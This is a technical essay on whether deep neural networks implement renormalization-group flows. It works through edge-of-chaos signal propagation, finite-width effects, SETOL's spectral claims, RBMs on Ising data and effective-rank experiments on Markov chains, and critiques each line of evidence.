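Each layer multiplies a small difference 1 − c by χ. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and all inputs become more alike with depth. If χ is above 1, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a second fixed point c* below 1. The boundary between the phases, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos.

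The slope χ also sets a depth scale. In the ordered phase, 1 − c falls as exp(−l/ξ) after l layers, with ξ = −1/ln χ. This depth is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99, and it diverges at χ = 1. The correlation length of the Ising chain, −1/ln tanh K, has the same form. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on networks of many depths, trained on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ. The slope also affects the gradients, which carry the training signal backwards through the layers. Their mean square changes by a factor of χ per layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Critical initialization, the choice of σ_w and σ_b that makes χ equal to 1, avoids both problems.

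Dropout, a common training technique, can remove the critical point by switching off different random units for each input. If every unit stays on with probability 0.9 and there are no biases, even two copies of the same input have a correlation of only 0.9 after one layer. The value c = 1 is then not a fixed point, and Schoenholz and colleagues found that ξ no longer diverges at any weight variance.

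### ReLU layer by layer

For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, E[φ(h)²] is exactly q/2, because half of a zero-mean Gaussian's mean square comes from its positive values. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, q stays at whatever value it starts from, and χ is 1.

For two uncorrelated inputs, the average of the product φ(h)φ(h′) is the square of the average of φ(h), which is q/2π. Doubling this and dividing by q gives a correlation of 1/π, or 0.318, after one layer. For any other pair, let θ be the angle whose cosine is c. The map is

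c_next = c + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

The next two layers give correlations of 0.494 and 0.605. After ten layers the correlation is 0.87, so the network represents two uncorrelated inputs as similar.

Because the slope at c = 1 is exactly 1, the approach to the fixed point is slower than exponential. For small angles the bracket is about θ³/3, so each layer reduces the angle by θ²/3π. After many layers θ ≈ 3π/l, and hence

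1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l².

This formula is accurate only at great depth. At ten layers it gives 0.44 where the exact map gives 0.13, and at a hundred layers it gives 0.0044 where the map gives 0.0036. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves in general that correlations still converge to 1 at the edge of chaos, but more slowly.

The approach also erases the starting point. A pair that begins with correlation 0.494 is always two layers ahead of a pair that begins at 0. After a hundred layers, 1 − c is about 0.0035 for one pair and 0.0036 for the other. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calls this the compression of input similarities and gives the corresponding rule for smooth functions such as tanh. With ε = 1 − c,

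ε_next = χε − κε²,

where κ depends on the curvature of φ. At χ = 1, the solution tends to 1/(κl), so the difference decays as 1/l for smooth functions and as 1/l² for ReLU, which has a kink.

### An RG step that merges layers

The map passes part of the test because it repeats and has a fixed point where its slope can be calculated. But applying it once is not an RG step, because the number of units stays at N, so there is no coarse-graining, and no rescaling restores the unit of length.

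*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests a better way to look at the layers, as time steps in a dynamical system. An absorbing phase transition occurs in systems that have a state they can enter but not leave. An epidemic, for example, can't restart once nobody is infected. Two identical inputs are in such a state because each layer maps them to identical outputs. An RG step would then compare the dynamics over short and long intervals.

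For the smooth map at χ = 1, we can write this step down:

1. Coarse-grain: record only every second layer. Applying the map twice gives ε − 2κε², plus terms of higher order.
2. Rescale: count depth in units of two layers, and replace ε by ε̃ = 2ε.
3. Read off the new map: ε̃_next = ε̃ − κε̃², to the same order.

The map has reproduced itself. The function ε/(1 + κε) does so exactly, to all orders, and is the fixed point of this flow.

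Perturbations have definite exponents. If χ = 1 + t, two layers multiply a small difference by (1 + t)², or about 1 + 2t, so t doubles. Since the step has b = 2, t has scaling dimension 1 and is RG-relevant. By the same argument as for a magnet, the depth scale should then diverge as 1/|t|, and the actual depth scale, −1/ln χ, does. A change in the cubic term of the map halves at each step, so it is RG-irrelevant with dimension −1. For ReLU, the same procedure works with ε̃ = 4ε and leads to a different fixed point, which accounts for the 1/l² decay.

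This is a literal use of the RG, with coarse-graining, rescaling and exponents that come from perturbations. It applies to a rule for the similarity of two inputs in a random network, and it works because every layer uses the same rule.

### Finite width

Even an untrained network follows the map exactly only in the limit of infinite width. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs as a random walk through the layers, with an average step of ln χ + a/N. A simple case shows why a is negative. If each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average distance over many networks stays constant. But a typical network has about as many layers of one kind as the other, and each pair multiplies the distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the distance shrinks.

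For ReLU, a is −5/2. In a network with 100 units per layer at critical initialization, the typical squared distance between nearby inputs therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 every 40 layers. Caesar also calculated the effect on gradients in a tanh network of width 64 and bias variance 0.05. At the infinite-width critical point, the median squared gradient shrinks to 8 per cent of its initial size after backpropagation through 96 layers. At the corrected critical point, where σ_w² is just over 0.1 larger, it shrinks to 83 per cent.

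Earlier calculations had found no shift of order 1/N, but simulations had found one. Caesar explains that they disagree because the calculations average over many networks, and a few networks in which the distance grows dominate that average. A single trained network is more likely to show the typical behaviour.

In the layer-merging flow, combining two layers doubles the correction a/N, as halving the width would. The inverse width is therefore a second RG-relevant perturbation, with scaling dimension 1. At any finite width, the infinite-width description breaks down once the depth becomes comparable to the width.

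### Classes of activation functions

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses this kind of analysis to sort activation functions φ into universality classes. Two functions are in the same class if they have the same limiting behaviour under representation group flow. One class contains the scale-invariant functions, for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. This class includes ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant slope α instead of setting them to zero.

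At critical initialization, scale-invariant functions keep the mean square q constant. Functions that level off behave differently. For tanh with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, φ(h)² is about h² − 2h⁴/3 when h is small. The Gaussian average of h⁴ is 3q², so

q_next ≈ q − 2q²,

and q falls as 1/(2l). If φ is the sine function, the same calculation gives q − q² and a decay of 1/l. The two functions have different prefactors but the same exponent, and the layer-merging flow explains why. Both maps have the form q − κq², and their differences in higher order are RG-irrelevant.

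Here "universality" has its physics sense, because a shared fixed point explains the agreement, although only for random networks of infinite width. The classification also depends on which quantity one follows. Under leaky ReLU, the angle between two inputs shrinks as

θ ≈ 3π(1 + α²) / ((1 − α)² l).

With α = 0.5 this is five times the ReLU value. With α = 1 the function is linear and the angle does not shrink at all, so its correlations behave quite differently from ReLU's, even though both functions are scale-invariant and therefore belong to the same class with respect to q.

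### A fixed point where all inputs look alike

Renormalization changes the couplings of a magnet's Hamiltonian at each step, whereas in an untrained network the kernel's value for a chosen pair of inputs changes from layer to layer. This change can be calculated for any pair of inputs, including two images of random noise, without a distribution of images.

The fixed points also have opposite roles. A magnet at its critical fixed point has structure on every scale, which physicists want to describe. At c = 1, the network's kernel has the same value for every pair of inputs, so it no longer distinguishes a cat from a truck. At c*, the other fixed point in the chaotic phase, every pair of distinct inputs also ends up with the same correlation.

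Suppose a set of inputs starts out mutually orthogonal, and after a hundred ReLU layers every pair has 1 − c = 0.0036, close to the fixed point at c = 1. Nearly all of the kernel's variance is now in its constant mode, which gives the same answer for every input. The modes that distinguish between inputs have 0.0036 of their former eigenvalue. By the formula for a lazy network's average output, the ridge would have to be about 280 times smaller for the network to learn those modes as well as before. Critical initialization is useful because it delays the approach to this fixed point for as long as possible.

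The map also cannot learn features, because it depends on two inputs only through their correlation. If two pictures of cats are as correlated as a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, the map gives the same result for both pairs. A trained classifier has to bring the representations of the two cats closer together and move those of the cat and the truck further apart.

### What training changes

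Training gives each layer its own weights, fitted to the data and to the other layers, so a network with 30 layers applies 30 different maps in sequence. Any computation in stages applies a sequence of maps, so the sequence alone is not evidence of a renormalization flow.

Trained layers that seem to apply different maps may still count as applying the same one, depending on how we compare them. Suppose that three layers multiply a signal by 2, by 5 and by 0.3, so that an input x becomes 2x, 10x and 3x. If we may choose a new unit for each layer's output, we can measure these values in units of 1, 2.5 and 0.375. They then become 2x, 4x and 8x, and every layer appears to double the signal. Invertible layers always allow such a choice, so the claim that they share a map is meaningful only if a rescaling rule fixes the units beforehand. Without such a rule, experiments on trained networks can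 at best provide indirect evidence.

In image classifiers, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, first rises and then falls with depth, as Ansuini and colleagues found in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019). If each layer just discarded a little more detail, we would expect it to fall steadily. In language models, the middle layers often provide better features for other tasks than the last layer does, as Skean and colleagues reported in *Layer by Layer* (2025). Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the input, but the amount that a simple readout can use peaks in the middle.

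The two results rule out a steady loss of dimension and a steady gain in useful features across layers. They don't strictly rule out a single map applied repeatedly, because repeating one map can raise a quantity before lowering it.

### Evidence for regularity across layers

The best evidence for regularity across layers comes from *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2023). He and Su measured how widely activations scatter within each class, relative to the distance between classes. In many trained classifiers, each layer reduces this ratio by roughly the same factor. If the factor is 0.8, ten layers reduce the ratio to about 11% of its initial value.

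We would expect a constant factor near a fixed point, where each step multiplies a perturbation by an eigenvalue. But quite different maps can change a single number by the same factor. Suppose the members of two classes scatter equally in eight directions. The first layer removes the scatter in four of these directions, the second in two of the remaining four, and the third in one of the remaining two. Each layer halves the total scatter, but no two layers act on the same directions, so a copy of the first layer could not replace the third.

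The constant factor also depends on the training conditions. In *Spring-Block Theory of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) varied the training noise and the strength of the nonlinearity, and found that the early layers did more of the separation in some regimes and the late layers did more in others. They model this as a chain of blocks joined by springs and subject to friction. In this model, equal separation across layers results from a balance between competing effects, and does not require the layers to apply the same map.

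In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. These changes did little harm in the middle of the network and much more near the input and output. Neighbouring middle layers also tend to have similar activations. These findings suggest but do not establish that the middle layers all do the same thing.

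Residual connections are a simpler explanation for why these models tolerate swapped layers. Each layer adds an update to its input and passes on the sum. Suppose two layers multiply their inputs by I + sA and I + sB, where I is the identity matrix, A and B are any two matrices, and s is small. Deleting one of the layers changes the result by an amount of order s, while swapping them changes it by s²(AB − BA). For s = 0.1, swapping changes the result by about a hundredth of the signal, even if A and B have nothing in common. Neighbouring activations are also similar because each layer passes its input along. Tolerance to swapping therefore shows that the updates are small or nearly independent of order. A better test for a repeated map would replace one layer with a copy of its neighbour and check whether the model still works.

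### Models that share weights between layers

Some networks do apply one map repeatedly by design. In *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai, Kolter and Koltun gave a single layer the same weights and the original input at every step, and solved directly for the activation that further steps would leave unchanged.

Such a model has one map and a fixed point, but it does not pass the test because this is a fixed point of the network's activations. For example, if the layer maps an activation z to z/2 + x, where x is the input, repetition leads to z = 2x. An input of 1 ends at 2 and an input of 3 ends at 6. The model is useful because different inputs lead to different fixed activations.

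An RG fixed point is a set of couplings, and many different systems approach the same one. The equilibrium model does not coarse-grain or rescale, and in the example every deviation from the fixed activation halves at each step. Because no perturbation grows, nothing corresponds to a magnet's deviation from its critical temperature. Still, a model with shared weights would be a sensible place to look for a flow, because it meets at least the first requirement, a repeated map, by design.

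### SETOL and the one-step condition

Martin and Hinrichs (2025) make a different claim, about each trained layer on its own. In *SETOL*, they propose a "semi-empirical" theory of learning for judging a layer's quality from its weights alone. They argue that an ideal layer satisfies a condition equivalent to a single step of Wilson's exact RG.

For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, the theory uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N. The layer strongly amplifies directions with large eigenvalues. In many trained networks, the density of the largest eigenvalues follows a power law, λ^−α, and earlier work by Martin and others associated the best layers with α close to 2. When α is below 2, a few directions dominate and the layer tends to overfit.

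The RG condition selects which directions to keep. With the eigenvalues scaled to a mean of 1, it keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, stopping where the product of those eigenvalues falls to 1. For example, if a small layer has the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, their mean is already 1 and the product of the first five is 1, so the rule keeps five directions and discards three. Martin and Hinrichs interpret the unit product as a volume-preserving change of variables, which they identify with the RG step.

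On its own, this condition does not distinguish good layers from bad ones. If the eigenvalues have a mean of 1, the largest is at least 1, and their product is at most 1 because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The running product, taken from the largest eigenvalue down, therefore always reaches or crosses 1. A layer with random weights also satisfies the condition, up to the rounding that comes from having a finite list.

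The second, empirical claim is that the cutoff chosen by the product rule coincides with the start of the power-law tail when α is near 2. To test it, Martin and Hinrichs trained small networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, using six learning rates from 0.01 to 0.32 and five random starts for each. In the first hidden layer, the gap between the two cutoffs shrank almost linearly as α fell towards 2. At the highest learning rate, α dropped below 2, the gap changed sign, and training and test errors rose sharply. The trend was weaker in the second hidden layer and did not hold at the highest rate. In pretrained image models, the gap also tended to shrink near α = 2, though some individual layers had large gaps there.

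Martin and Hinrichs also replaced each weight matrix with the part that the product rule keeps. The test error hardly changed, which suggests that the discarded directions contribute little to performance on new data. This was true at every learning rate and throughout training, including for layers with α well above 2, so it cannot be a sign that a layer has reached a special fixed point.

Even if the two cutoffs always agreed at α = 2, one step would not establish a flow. Decimating the Ising chain once takes K from 1 to 0.663, but we can't tell from this value alone where repeated decimation would take K.

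### Martin's proposed fixed point for each layer

Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, tries to supply the rest of the flow. Training steps drive this flow, so its fixed point is the shape that a layer's eigenvalue distribution approaches during training. Martin states that each layer has its own fixed point and that the network as a whole need not have one. Martin therefore does not claim that successive layers apply the same map.

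The argument for α = 2 counts how much successive ranges of eigenvalues contribute to the mean. If the density is Cλ^−α with α = 2, the range from Λ to bΛ contributes

∫ λ · Cλ⁻² dλ = C ln b,

which does not depend on Λ. The eigenvalues between 1 and 2 contribute as much as those between 10 and 20. If α were 3, each doubling of Λ would halve the contribution. Martin assigns the contribution a scaling dimension of 2 − α and calls it marginal at α = 2, meaning that it neither grows nor shrinks.

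This exponent is calculated from the measured α, whereas in a magnet the slope of the RG map at the fixed point determines the exponent y, which measurements can then confirm or refute. Martin acknowledges that a power law has no characteristic scale whatever its α, so the choice of α = 2 as marginal depends on using the mean. Martin points out that the same counting for the mean square would make α = 3 marginal. Using the mean has some justification because it is the first term in an expansion of SETOL's measure of layer quality, but the later terms may matter when the tail is heavy.

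Martin's own measurements only partly fit the idea. In five networks trained on handwritten digits, the first layer had an average α of 2.004. Four equal ranges on the logarithmic scale should then have contributed equally to the mean, but they contributed 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times their average. Martin suggests that the finite sample or the upper end of the spectrum may be responsible. The two cutoffs agreed quite well, with the product rule giving between 10 fewer and 13 more directions. In one network from the same experiment, the two tails each contained roughly 160 directions and differed by 3, but in another they differed by 83.

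Martin also develops the software that estimates α, and the paper is a preprint, so an independent test would be valuable. The paper states its main limitation, that scale counting "does not by itself prove a complete Wilsonian fixed point". At present, the evidence better supports treating α near 2 as an empirical sign of a well-trained layer than as the result of an RG flow.

### Requirements for a positive result

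To demonstrate a repeated map and a fixed point convincingly in a trained network, researchers would need to choose the variables and the rescaling rule before examining the layers they test. The variables could be the kernel's eigenvalues or the correlations between groups of units. The rule would need to define how to compare layers of different widths and which quantity corresponds to length, because the layer number does not determine the rescaling factor b.

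The next step would be to test whether a map estimated from some layers predicts the others. A map estimated from layers 5 to 10 should predict the change from layer 15 to layer 16 without further fitting. It should also still hold when the network's depth changes. Replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour should make little difference once the activations are on a common scale, and adding more copies should continue the flow in the predicted direction.

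The exponents would then come from how small perturbations grow. A perturbation that grows by a factor of 1.2 in one step should grow by 1.44 in two steps and 2.07 in four, and should keep pointing in the same direction in the rescaled variables. With b = 2, its scaling dimension would be ln 1.2/ln 2, or about 0.26. A perturbation that grows by 1.2 on average, but in a new direction at each layer, would have no scaling dimension.

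Finally, the exponent should predict something that was not used to measure it. In an untrained network, a scaling dimension of 1 for χ − 1 correctly predicts how the depth scale ξ diverges. In a trained network, the exponent should similarly predict how the network's behaviour changes with depth, and the prediction should hold across different widths, activation functions and random starting weights. This test is easiest to attempt on data whose own flow is already known, such as a Markov chain.

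## Comparing a trained network with a known renormalization flow

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. If the matrix P lists these probabilities, keeping every second symbol produces another Markov chain, with matrix P², so one RG step squares P. Correlations between symbols k places apart fall roughly as |λ₂|^k, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of P in magnitude. The correlation length is therefore ξ = −1/ln|λ₂|, and each step halves it. (The Ising chain is the case of two symbols, with λ₂ = tanh K.)

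The two-dimensional Ising model is a harder test because its flow can go in two directions. An RG step raises the temperature T = 1/K if it starts slightly above the critical temperature, T_c = 2.27, and lowers it if it starts slightly below. Because ν is 1, the deviation from T_c doubles whenever the length unit doubles.

### An RBM that flows towards the critical point

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained RBMs on simulated Ising configurations of 10 × 10 spins. The full training set contained 1,000 configurations at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then passed a new configuration up to the hidden units and back down to the visible ones, which gave another configuration of 100 spins. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, and a second network, trained with temperature labels, estimated the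 temperature at each stage.

| Training temperatures | Hidden units | End of the flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | Near T_c |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | Infinite temperature |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | Infinite temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | Zero temperature |

In the first case, configurations that started at T = 0 reached T_c after several iterations, and those that started at T = 6 reached it after about 50. An RG flow would have moved away from T_c. With 225 hidden units, the estimated temperature was close to T_c after ten iterations but then kept rising.

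Much of the reversal follows from the procedure. Alternately drawing hidden units given the visible ones and visible units given the hidden ones is a standard way to sample from an RBM's own distribution. After enough repetitions, the configurations are typical of that distribution and no longer depend on the starting point. The end of the flow is therefore stable by construction, and its position depends on the training. No step reduces the number of spins or changes the unit of length, so there is no reason to expect the instability of an RG fixed point.

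It is less obvious why the flow should end at T_c. An RBM that reproduced the mixed training set perfectly would give readings spread over all 25 temperatures. Iso and colleagues conjecture that critical configurations are stable because they contain clusters of every size and so combine the features of all the other temperatures. In support, they report that the flow still approached T_c after they removed the two training temperatures closest to it.

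Averaging may also contribute. In the exact solution for a large magnet, the average product of neighbouring spins falls from 1 at T = 0 to 0.17 at T = 6. Its mean over the 25 training temperatures is about 0.56, the value for a magnet at T = 2.5. An RBM with too few hidden units to represent the whole mixture might reproduce this average instead. Averaging cannot be the full explanation, because Iso and colleagues obtained similar results when they extended the training set to T = 10 and added infinite temperature, which gives a mean product matching that of a magnet at about T = 3.2.

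They conjecture that the surplus hidden units in the larger RBMs learn noise, and the weights are consistent with this. The matrix WWᵀ measures how strongly two visible spins share hidden units. With 400 hidden units it was nearly diagonal, so each spin was reproduced mostly from itself, while with 16 it also had large entries for neighbouring spins. The training method may also matter, because it compared the data only with reconstructions after one iteration and did not force the configurations after hundreds of iterations to resemble the data.

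### Correlations at two length scales

A temperature estimate reduces a configuration to one number, so a non-critical configuration could still be assigned the critical temperature. de Mello Koch and colleagues therefore measured how correlations in the iterated configurations depend on distance. At the critical point, the correlation between a quantity's values at two points a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is again 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the local energy. Between r = 1 and r = 4, the spin correlation falls to 71 per cent of its value at r = 1 and the energy correlation to 6 per cent, so the energy probes shorter scales.

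The RBM had 100 visible and 81 hidden units. After 26 iterations, the magnetization followed a power law with exponent 0.126, compared with the exact value of 1/8, although two constants were fitted to only three temperatures. The distance dependence of the spin correlations gave a value slightly below 1/8 at T = 2.2 and slightly above it at T = 2.3, as expected.

The energy correlations did not match. The estimates of Δ never settled with further iterations, and their error bars were larger than the range of the plot. Lattice size does not explain this, since ordinary simulations on lattices of 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 spins gave Δ = 1.01 and 1.02. The failure is serious for the comparison with RG because the energy couples to temperature, and its exponent determines ν through y = 2 − Δ. The iterated RBM thus reproduces the slowest-decaying correlation of the critical magnet but not the exponent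 that describes how a magnet leaves the critical point.

### One layer against one RG step

Mehta and Schwab had proposed comparing successive layers with successive RG steps, rather than iterating a single RBM. De Mello Koch and colleagues also tested this version, using 30,000 configurations of 32 × 32 spins near T_c. For the RG, they averaged blocks of 2 × 2 spins, reducing 1,024 spins to 256 and then to 64. They built a stack of two RBMs with layers of the same sizes and measured the correlation of every hidden unit with every visible spin.

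In both systems, a typical hidden variable correlated most strongly with one compact patch of the lattice. Since the architecture of an RBM does not favour such patches, the network had learned from the data which spins were neighbours. A measure of the patches' extent fell off with distance at a similar rate in both systems, apart from a constant offset in the RBM that the researchers could not explain. On a larger lattice of 48 × 48 spins, some hidden units correlated with several separate patches, which does not happen in block averaging.

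Still, a patch is only modest evidence of coarse-graining. At T_c, a spin has a correlation of 0.71 with each of its neighbours, so a hidden unit that merely copied one visible spin would also show a bright spot surrounded by a halo. A layer that copied all 1,024 spins would show 1,024 such patches without discarding any information.

The flow of temperature is more decisive. De Mello Koch and colleagues expected the temperature to roughly double with each RG step, and for three steps of block averaging they measured about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. This flow has weaknesses as a reference. Near the fixed point, the deviation from T_c doubles rather than the temperature itself, so a critical magnet should not heat up at all. They also describe the starting configurations as critical in one place and as having T = 2.7 in another. Finally, block averages can fall between −1 and +1, while ordinary Ising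 spins take only those two values.

The stack of three RBMs, with layers of 4,096, 1,024, 256 and 64 units, did not match even this loose reference. With input at T = 2.269 or T = 2, the temperature was still close to T_c after the first layer, jumped to a high value in the second and stayed there in the third. With input at T = 2.7, the temperature was lower after the third layer than after the second. The T = 2 result is the most telling because that input is below T_c, so RG steps should lower its temperature, but the RBMs raised it in the same way as they did for the critical input. De Mello Koch and colleagues conclude that the mismatch casts doubt on "the identification of layers of a deep network with steps" of RG.

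*Short-sighted Deep Learning* (2020), a follow-up by members of the same group, studied a magnet whose spins also interact over long distances. In this model the iterated RBM did not converge to the right exponent for the spin either, so the earlier agreement does not extend to it. The stacked RBMs flowed towards low temperatures, while the RG flow went towards high ones.

### Relative entropy and curves that only rise

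Relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) can measure how far a distribution has moved from its starting point. Unlike a temperature, it applies to any network. *Towards Quantifying Information Flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2022) calculated it for Ising models under decimation and for a feedforward network as a function of depth. In both, it rose steadily and then levelled off.

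A process unrelated to renormalization can produce a similar curve. For a neighbouring pair of spins in the Ising chain at K = 1, the relative entropy between the initial statistics and those after one to four steps of decimation is 0.04, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.46 bits. A second process keeps every spin in place and flips each one with a probability of 10 per cent at every step. It involves no coarse-graining, rescaling or new couplings, yet it gives 0.08, 0.19, 0.28 and 0.34 bits. Both sequences approach 0.47 bits because both processes end with independent spins.

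The measure also does not capture the direction of the flow. A two-dimensional magnet flows to disorder if it starts above T_c and to order if it starts below, but in both cases it moves further and further from where it began. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson accordingly found that relative entropy did not distinguish the phases of the magnet or those of random networks, although both systems have a critical point. The similar curves would be stronger evidence if their numerical details also agreed, such as how fast they level off and how that rate depends on the initial couplings.

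### Effective rank on Markov chains

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, varied the correlation length of the data to see whether a network responds as the RG would suggest. They describe earlier treatments as qualitative, overlooking the measurements of temperature and exponents discussed above, and they attribute the paper by Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel to the wrong authors. Their experiment is still unusually controlled.

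The data were sequences of 64 symbols from two Markov chains, each with 16 possible symbols. One chain had λ₂ ≈ 0.44 and ξ ≈ 1.2, and the other had λ₂ ≈ 0.86 and ξ ≈ 6.7. The network had six residual blocks, each adding an update to a vector of 64 numbers. It had no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, so it processed every position separately. Haggi-Mani and Rish replaced 15 per cent of the symbols with zero vectors and trained the network to predict the missing symbols.

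They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations have substantial size. Stack the activations for all positions into a matrix with singular values σᵢ, and let pᵢ be each value's share of the total. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. After training, the effective rank for the chain with the short correlation length fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 after the last block, a reported 8.4-fold compression. For the chain with the long correlation length, it stayed between about 8 and 11 throughout.

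Haggi-Mani and Rish also found that this result changed if they first averaged the activations over the 64 positions of each sequence. The second network then seemed to compress 6.5-fold as well. A slowly mixing chain stays among a few symbols for a long time, so the averages of different sequences fall into a small number of clusters, and a matrix of these averages has a low effective rank whatever the network does. Averaging also hid where the network was active, reducing the largest change between two layers from 0.56 to 0.09 on their scale.

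Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude from the measurements at single positions that the network "correctly identifies which degrees of freedom are relevant" and discards the rest. In the RG, however, neither chain keeps its correlations. Three decimations reduce ξ from 6.7 to 0.8, which is below the starting value of the other chain, so if each layer corresponded to one decimation, six layers would be more than enough for both chains' correlations to collapse. Haggi-Mani and Rish propose to test whether the depth at which the collapse occurs grows in proportion to ξ. Under decimation, it would instead grow logarithmically, with one more step for every doubling of ξ.

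### What the network could learn from the chain

A more basic problem is that this network had no access to correlations. A masked position contains a zero vector, and without attention it receives no information from its neighbours. The best possible prediction is therefore the overall frequency of each symbol, as Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge. They treat this as an artifact and maintain that the ranks still reflect the correlation length, but in this set-up the ranks could hardly do so.

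The effective rank was evaluated on sequences without masks, where the activation at a position depends only on the symbol there. The matrix of activations therefore has at most 16 different rows, however many positions it covers. Shuffling all the symbols in the evaluation set would destroy every correlation between neighbours, but it would only reorder the rows and leave the singular values unchanged.

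Training is also almost unaffected by the chain's correlation length. The loss includes only masked positions, where the input is always zero, so the expected gradient depends on the frequencies of the symbols and not on their order. Two chains with equal symbol frequencies but different correlation lengths would give the same expected gradient at every step. Only the random scatter of the gradient around its average could differ.

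The two chains had different symbol frequencies. The first used its 16 symbols almost evenly, and the second concentrated on a few. Their entropies, 2.722 and 2.212 nats, are those of about 15 and 9 equally common symbols. This difference affects both the training target and the measured rank, and it is the obvious alternative to correlation length as an explanation. Haggi-Mani and Rish mention the gap in rank at the input, 14.4 against 11.2, as a confound. A simple control could separate the two explanations by drawing every symbol independently with the second chain's frequencies. The correlation length would then be zero, and on their interpretation the rank should collapse, but if the set-up is as described, it should stay high.

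The mismatch between training and measurement also undermines the claim about task-relevant information. The loss never depends on what the network does with an unmasked symbol. Training adjusts the blocks so that a zero vector leads to the right frequencies, and what happens to the 16 symbol vectors is a side effect. The first network lost dimensions that were useless for its predictions, but the second kept 8 to 11 such dimensions.

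The timing supports the same conclusion. For the first chain, the loss came close to its minimum after very few steps, but the effective rank after the third block stayed near 8 until step 8,000 of 10,000, then dropped to 3.4. One possible cause of this late drop is the optimizer, Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients and so can keep moving the weights when the gradients are little more than noise.

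Effective rank can be low even when no information has been lost. Suppose the 16 symbols are equally common and their vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, which gives an effective rank of 16. If a block adds the same vector of length 30 to each of them, perpendicular to all 16, the effective rank drops to 1.9, but the distances between the symbols stay the same. Blocks trained on a single input could well produce such a shared shift, and recomputing the rank after subtracting the average activation would reveal it.

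The reported effective rank at the input does not fit the paper's description of the experiment. The first operation multiplies the input by a matrix and adds no constant, so a zero vector gives zero whatever the matrix is, and training cannot change that result. The effective rank at the input should therefore be the same before and after training, but the paper reports 16.0 before and 14.4 after. Some detail of the experiment probably differs from the description.

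### Layers that change little

Haggi-Mani and Rish also measured how much each block changes the kernel. They subtracted the average activation, calculated the similarity of every pair of positions before and after the block, and compared the two sets of similarities. A change of 0 means the two sets are the same up to an overall factor, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

| Block | Effective rank after it, ξ ≈ 1.2 | Change in kernel, ξ ≈ 1.2 | Change in kernel, ξ ≈ 6.7 |
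|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 0.253 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.266 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.292 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.077 | 0.383 |

They summarize this as change concentrated at one or two layers. That is accurate for the chain with ξ ≈ 6.7, where the second and sixth blocks account for 92 per cent of the total change, but for the other chain, the change is spread almost evenly over the first three blocks.

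They interpret the blocks in between, which barely change the activations, as a fixed point that the network reaches, stays at and then leaves. If the same map acted at every layer, activations that it left unchanged would stay unchanged at every later layer. Tiny deviations could grow, but here the changes shrink from 0.004 to 0.003 to 0.001 before the sixth block produces a change of 0.383, so the sixth block evidently applies a different map. A residual block that has learned to add almost nothing also leaves its input nearly unchanged, even if no flow has reached a fixed point, so the plateau is at most a fixed point of the activations.

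Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute the last jump to the need to make the symbols separable for the output layer. The loss cannot create that need, because minimizing it never requires the network to distinguish one unmasked symbol from another.

The first chain also shows that the two measures disagree about where the network is at rest. During the fourth and fifth blocks the kernel hardly changes, yet the effective rank falls from 3.4 to 2.2. A growing shared shift would have exactly this effect, since the kernel comparison subtracts the average and the rank does not. (The comparison also gives most weight to the largest directions, so it could have missed the loss of small ones.)

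The experiment would be a proper test if the network could combine positions, for example through attention or convolution, and if the chains had equal symbol frequencies and different values of λ₂. Haggi-Mani and Rish suggest perturbing the input along the eigenvectors of P and measuring how fast each perturbation decays from layer to layer. Under decimation, a perturbation with eigenvalue λ should have eigenvalue λ² after one step, a specific prediction that a network could fail to match.

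### A theorem about optimal features

A proof could establish an exact match where measurements only suggest one. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, consider fully connected deep neural networks (FCDNNs) and inputs x with N components, whose probability density is proportional to

exp(−θ₁|x|² − θ₂|x|⁴ − … − θ_R|x|^(2R)).

They treat the θ_r as couplings. Their theorem states that when training reaches its optimum, the couplings of the last hidden layer equal the fixed-point couplings of the data under the RG.

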